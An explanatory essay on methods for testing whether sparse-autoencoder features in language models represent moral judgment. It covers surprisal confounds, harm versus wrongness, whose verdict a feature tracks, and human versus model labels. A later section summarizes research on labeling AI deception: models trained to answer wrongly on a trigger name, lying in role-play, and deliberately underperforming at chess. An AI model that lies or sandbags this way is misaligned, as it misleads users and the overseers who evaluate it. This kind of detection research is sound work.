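The usual measure is surprisal, $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to a token given the earlier ones. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The values below are invented.

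| | "… and that was cruel." | "… and that was wonderful." |
|---|---|---|
| Tom kicked the dog | 10 bits | 16 bits |
| Tom fed the dog | 13 bits | 7 bits |

Suppose a feature's activation equals the surprisal. By the formulas used for Nora's theft, its stance effect is 0, its act effect is 3 and its interaction is −6. In this example, crossing act with stance therefore removes surprisal from the stance effect. Surprisal still contributes to the act effect, because kicking a dog is rarer than feeding one, and to the interaction, where a feature for endorsed wrongdoing would also appear.

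Choosing texts with equal surprisal would remedy this, but it can make the texts differ more in other ways. To make the condemnation of the kick as unexpected as the praise, the experimenter might replace "cruel" with the less expected "heinous", or "wonderful" with the more expected "great". But "heinous" is more formal than "great", and much stronger. *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design* (Breaugh and Arnold, 2007) discusses this side effect as systematic unmatching, in which groups matched on one variable can end up further apart on others.

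They also warn of regression toward different means, because the surprisal of one wording is an imperfect measure of how expected the idea is. Suppose condemnations average 40 bits and endorsements 60, and the experimenter picts texts of 50 bits from both groups. If 80% of a text's distance from its group's average carries over to a paraphrase, paraphrases of the chosen condemnations will average $40 + 0.8\cdot10 = 48$ bits and those of the endorsements $60 - 0.8\cdot10 = 52$. The paraphrases then differ by 4 bits on average, although the original texts matched exactly.

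Moral pairs face a further difficulty that grammatical pairs avoid. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain that a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is and on whether its form is grammatical. In simplified form, for two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ with messages $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$\log\frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_2)} \approx \log\frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)} + \text{difference due to form}$$

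A good grammatical pair expresses nearly the same message twice, so the difference in message probability is close to zero and the comparison isolates grammar. In a moral pair, both versions are grammatical but their messages differ. For example, comforting a child and mocking one are not equally common in text. The two versions can be equally probable only if another part of the message offsets that difference.

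Reversing the correlation with probability may be better than removing it. The grammaticality study trained probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that had merely learned probability would then fail on ordinary sentences. Across 25 models, the largest loss of accuracy was 3.19 percentage points. An SAE feature needs no new training, so the experimenter can compare unexpected condemnations with expected endorsements. In the usual comparison, the condemnations are the more expected texts, so a feature that is more active on condemnations in both comparisons isn't simply following how expected a text is.

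There is a little direct evidence on moral text. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) had Qwen2.5 7B rate the morality of 68 sentences and compared the ratings with perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token. The correlation was only −0.149. This is reassuring for descriptions of good and bad acts, but the sentences contain no explicit verdicts, so the result doesn't cover praise of cruelty.

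A related problem is how well the cue fits the content, since a cue that suits the moral pairs widens their gaps. Liga and colleagues repeated their comparison of attention heads on pairs with equal gaps, among other checks. The ratio of moral to other-norm shares stayed between 0.95 and 1.12 with the cue word, and between 0.86 and 1.03 without it. Fit therefore doesn't explain the result for the heads, but it may still explain why some SAE features set moral pairs apart only under a moral cue.

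### When harm is part of the wrong

Many acts are wrong because they hurt someone. If an experimenter rewrites a moral pair so that neither version causes harm, the feature may stop distinguishing the versions because neither is wrong any more. An act can also hurt someone without being wrong, as when a boxer is hit in a fight he agreed to.

| Text | Harm detector | Wrongness detector | Bus-stop detector |
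|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan punched Leo at the bus stop. | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ivan punched Leo in the boxing ring. | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ivan greeted Leo at the bus stop. | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ivan greeted Leo in the boxing ring. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither greeting causes harm, and a wrongness detector is inactive on both. The two punches cause equal harm but differ in consent, so that pair preserves the moral difference.

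The wrongness detector has a main effect of harm of $(8+0)/2-(0+0)/2=4$. Subtracting every effect of harm as contamination would discard part of a correct response. The more informative result is that harm raises the detector's value at the bus stop but not in the ring. A feature that adds up "punched" and "bus stop" and applies a threshold would give the same four values, so the encoder's value before ReLU is needed here too. A punch is also less expected at a bus stop than in a ring, so typicality is again a confound. Other pairs should make the wrong act the more expected one, for instance a robber who cuts a stranger with a knife and a surgeon who cuts a willing patient with a kitchen knife in an emergency.

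The twin pairs of Liga and colleagues instead keep the harm the same but change who bears it. This design assumes that risking one's own life is imprudent but not immoral, which some ethical traditions deny.

A third option is to use harmless wrongs, such as secretly reading a friend's diary without anyone ever finding out. A feature that responds to these can't be a simple harm detector. But if it stays inactive, the experimenter learns little, because anyone who thinks wrongness always requires harm would expect that result.

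### Whose verdict the feature represents

When a text describes a theft, the model may evaluate the theft, represent the narrator's opinion of it, or predict what people would say about it. These three judgments usually agree. The third row of the table applies to a model that condemns the practice when asked but predicts that most people would accept it.

| Text | Narrator condemns | Most people would condemn | Model condemns |
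|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper denounces the sale of captured sailors. | yes | yes | yes |
| A captain's diary from 1780 praises the sale. | no | yes | yes |
| A farming manual explains how to keep pigs in narrow crates. | no | no | yes |

The diary separates the narrator's verdict from the model's own verdict and from the model's forecast of what most people would say. Separating the last two requires cases like the pig crates, which the experimenter can't identify from the text alone. The experimenter has to ask the model, in separate runs, whether the practice is wrong and whether most people would call it wrong, then keep the cases where the answers differ. The feature's activation should be measured on the description, before either question appears.

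Even then, the direct answer may reflect the model's prediction of what a well-behaved assistant is supposed to say. The answer can also change with the role the model takes. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick judged dilemmas from the position of the narrator or the narrator's opponent. Taking a side changed their judgments substantially, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that the models would shift blame to the other party.

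Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) offer a workable definition of a model's beliefs in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They attribute a belief to a model to the extent that the belief helps predict its behavior. By analogy, the model's own evaluation would be the one that predicts its choices across many situations. The paper also notes that in pure conversation a model's statements are its only actions, so there is nothing independent to check them against. If a model uses tools to manage a farm's orders, however, the experimenter can see whether it buys the crates.

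Causal tests can then link the feature to one of the verdicts. If ablating the feature makes the model less likely to call the crates wrong and more likely to order them, but leaves its forecast of public opinion unchanged, the feature more likely represents the model's own evaluation. If only the forecast changes, it more likely represents public opinion.

Studies need to ask several questions, because an effect on one answer may not extend to another. Liga and colleagues computed the direction from other-norm phrases to moral phrases and added it to the hidden states. All 14 models became more likely to call a matter moral when asked what kind of matter it was. When the prompt ended in a bare "is", however, the same direction lowered the evaluation of every kind of pair, not of moral pairs in particular.

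### Human labels and the model's own distinctions

Even when human ratings confirm that readers see the intended contrast, the model may divide the texts differently. Cho and colleagues took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. Morality and grammaticality were almost uncorrelated in people's ratings (0.05), but their correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B's ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and that of a faultless sentence about funding clean water at 9.29.

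A second set placed objects such as watches in the background of the same actions. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings, but only at 0.24 with the objects' actual prices. So two properties that are independent for readers may not be independent for the model, and an experimenter should report both sets of correlations. Cho and colleagues also found that intervening on the moral direction repaired the confusion, which is causal evidence that moral information had influenced the other ratings. They reversed the hidden state's component along that direction, a stronger change than ordinary ablation, because removing the component had not given reliable results in their validation tests.

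The gap between label and model is widest for deception, where the label itself depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three obstacles to labeling it:

- The behavior may be a reflex. Researchers can train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, and it need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
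- The model may be playing a role. Asked to act as a guard who hides a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro described how it snapped to attention before it lied, as if writing fiction.
- The prompt may change the model's beliefs. Gemini is hard to talk out of the claim that it is Qwen once a system prompt has told it so. In the role-play scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked.

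A feature labeled "deception" could be inactive in all three situations and still detect strategic deception perfectly. It could also be active in all three because it responds to fiction or to contradictions between contexts.

One reply is that researchers can study lies instead, defined as statements that the model believes to be false. Lies are easier to produce, and lies about simple facts are easier to label because the experimenter can first ask the question in a neutral setting. Smith and colleagues find this promising but think that versions of all three problems remain. It is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a false statement, and a belief that the model expresses in one context may not persist in the next. Studying lies also leaves out cases where a model produces whatever sounds convincing without registering whether it is true.

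Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried the belief-based approach on a large scale. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. The dataset has about 200,000 examples from eight model families. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. In one category, where models judge text differently when it appears to be their own, 46% changed. GPT-5's agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% to 100% across seven categories, with about ten examples in each. GPT-5's instructions were to compare the reply with the evidence and not to infer intent, so the final labels only partly reflect the tested model's beliefs.

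The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the lie types. The score (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Training transferred between lie types that were similar on the surface. For example, training on denials of the ability to draw with text characters helped with deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may partly explain the limited transfer. If a model holds different beliefs while it plays a spokesperson, its statement is not a lie, and a detector trained to label it as one learns to recognize a change of context.

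These detectors are fine-tuned models, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SAE features, but the labeling problem does. Belief-based labels seem to me an improvement for plain factual questions, where the neutral answer stays the same when the question is reworded, but a weak basis for anything that involves a persona. A deception feature should pass tests on the factual questions first, and also on several types of lie that share no wording.

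### The models and texts behind the evidence

The most controlled evidence on moral components, from Liga and colleagues, covers 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters but uses only short English phrases and one set of one-sentence scenarios. Even the instruction-tuned models received raw text without chat formatting, so the results show how they complete a sentence rather than how they answer a user. Liga and colleagues read the judgment mainly from the next word and did not measure longer explanations or actions. The SAE results are even narrower, because the dictionaries cover only seven of the models, at one to four layers each, and capture little of the difference between versions.

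Larger models may behave differently, in a direction that is hard to predict. Grammar probes succeeded on 13% of test sets in a model with 14 million parameters and on 94% in one with 14 billion. The confusion between moral and grammatical value had almost no correlation with parameter count (0.03), but it tended to be similar in models from the same family. Testing one large model from a new family may therefore be more informative than testing another size from a family already tested.

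Features should also be tested in other languages. In the grammaticality study, probes trained on English performed almost as well on five other languages in the Llama models, but much worse in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B. An ethics feature that passes every English test could still be detecting English moral vocabulary. Translating the pairs would check this if native speakers rated them again, since a phrase that is merely rude in one language may be a moral insult in another.
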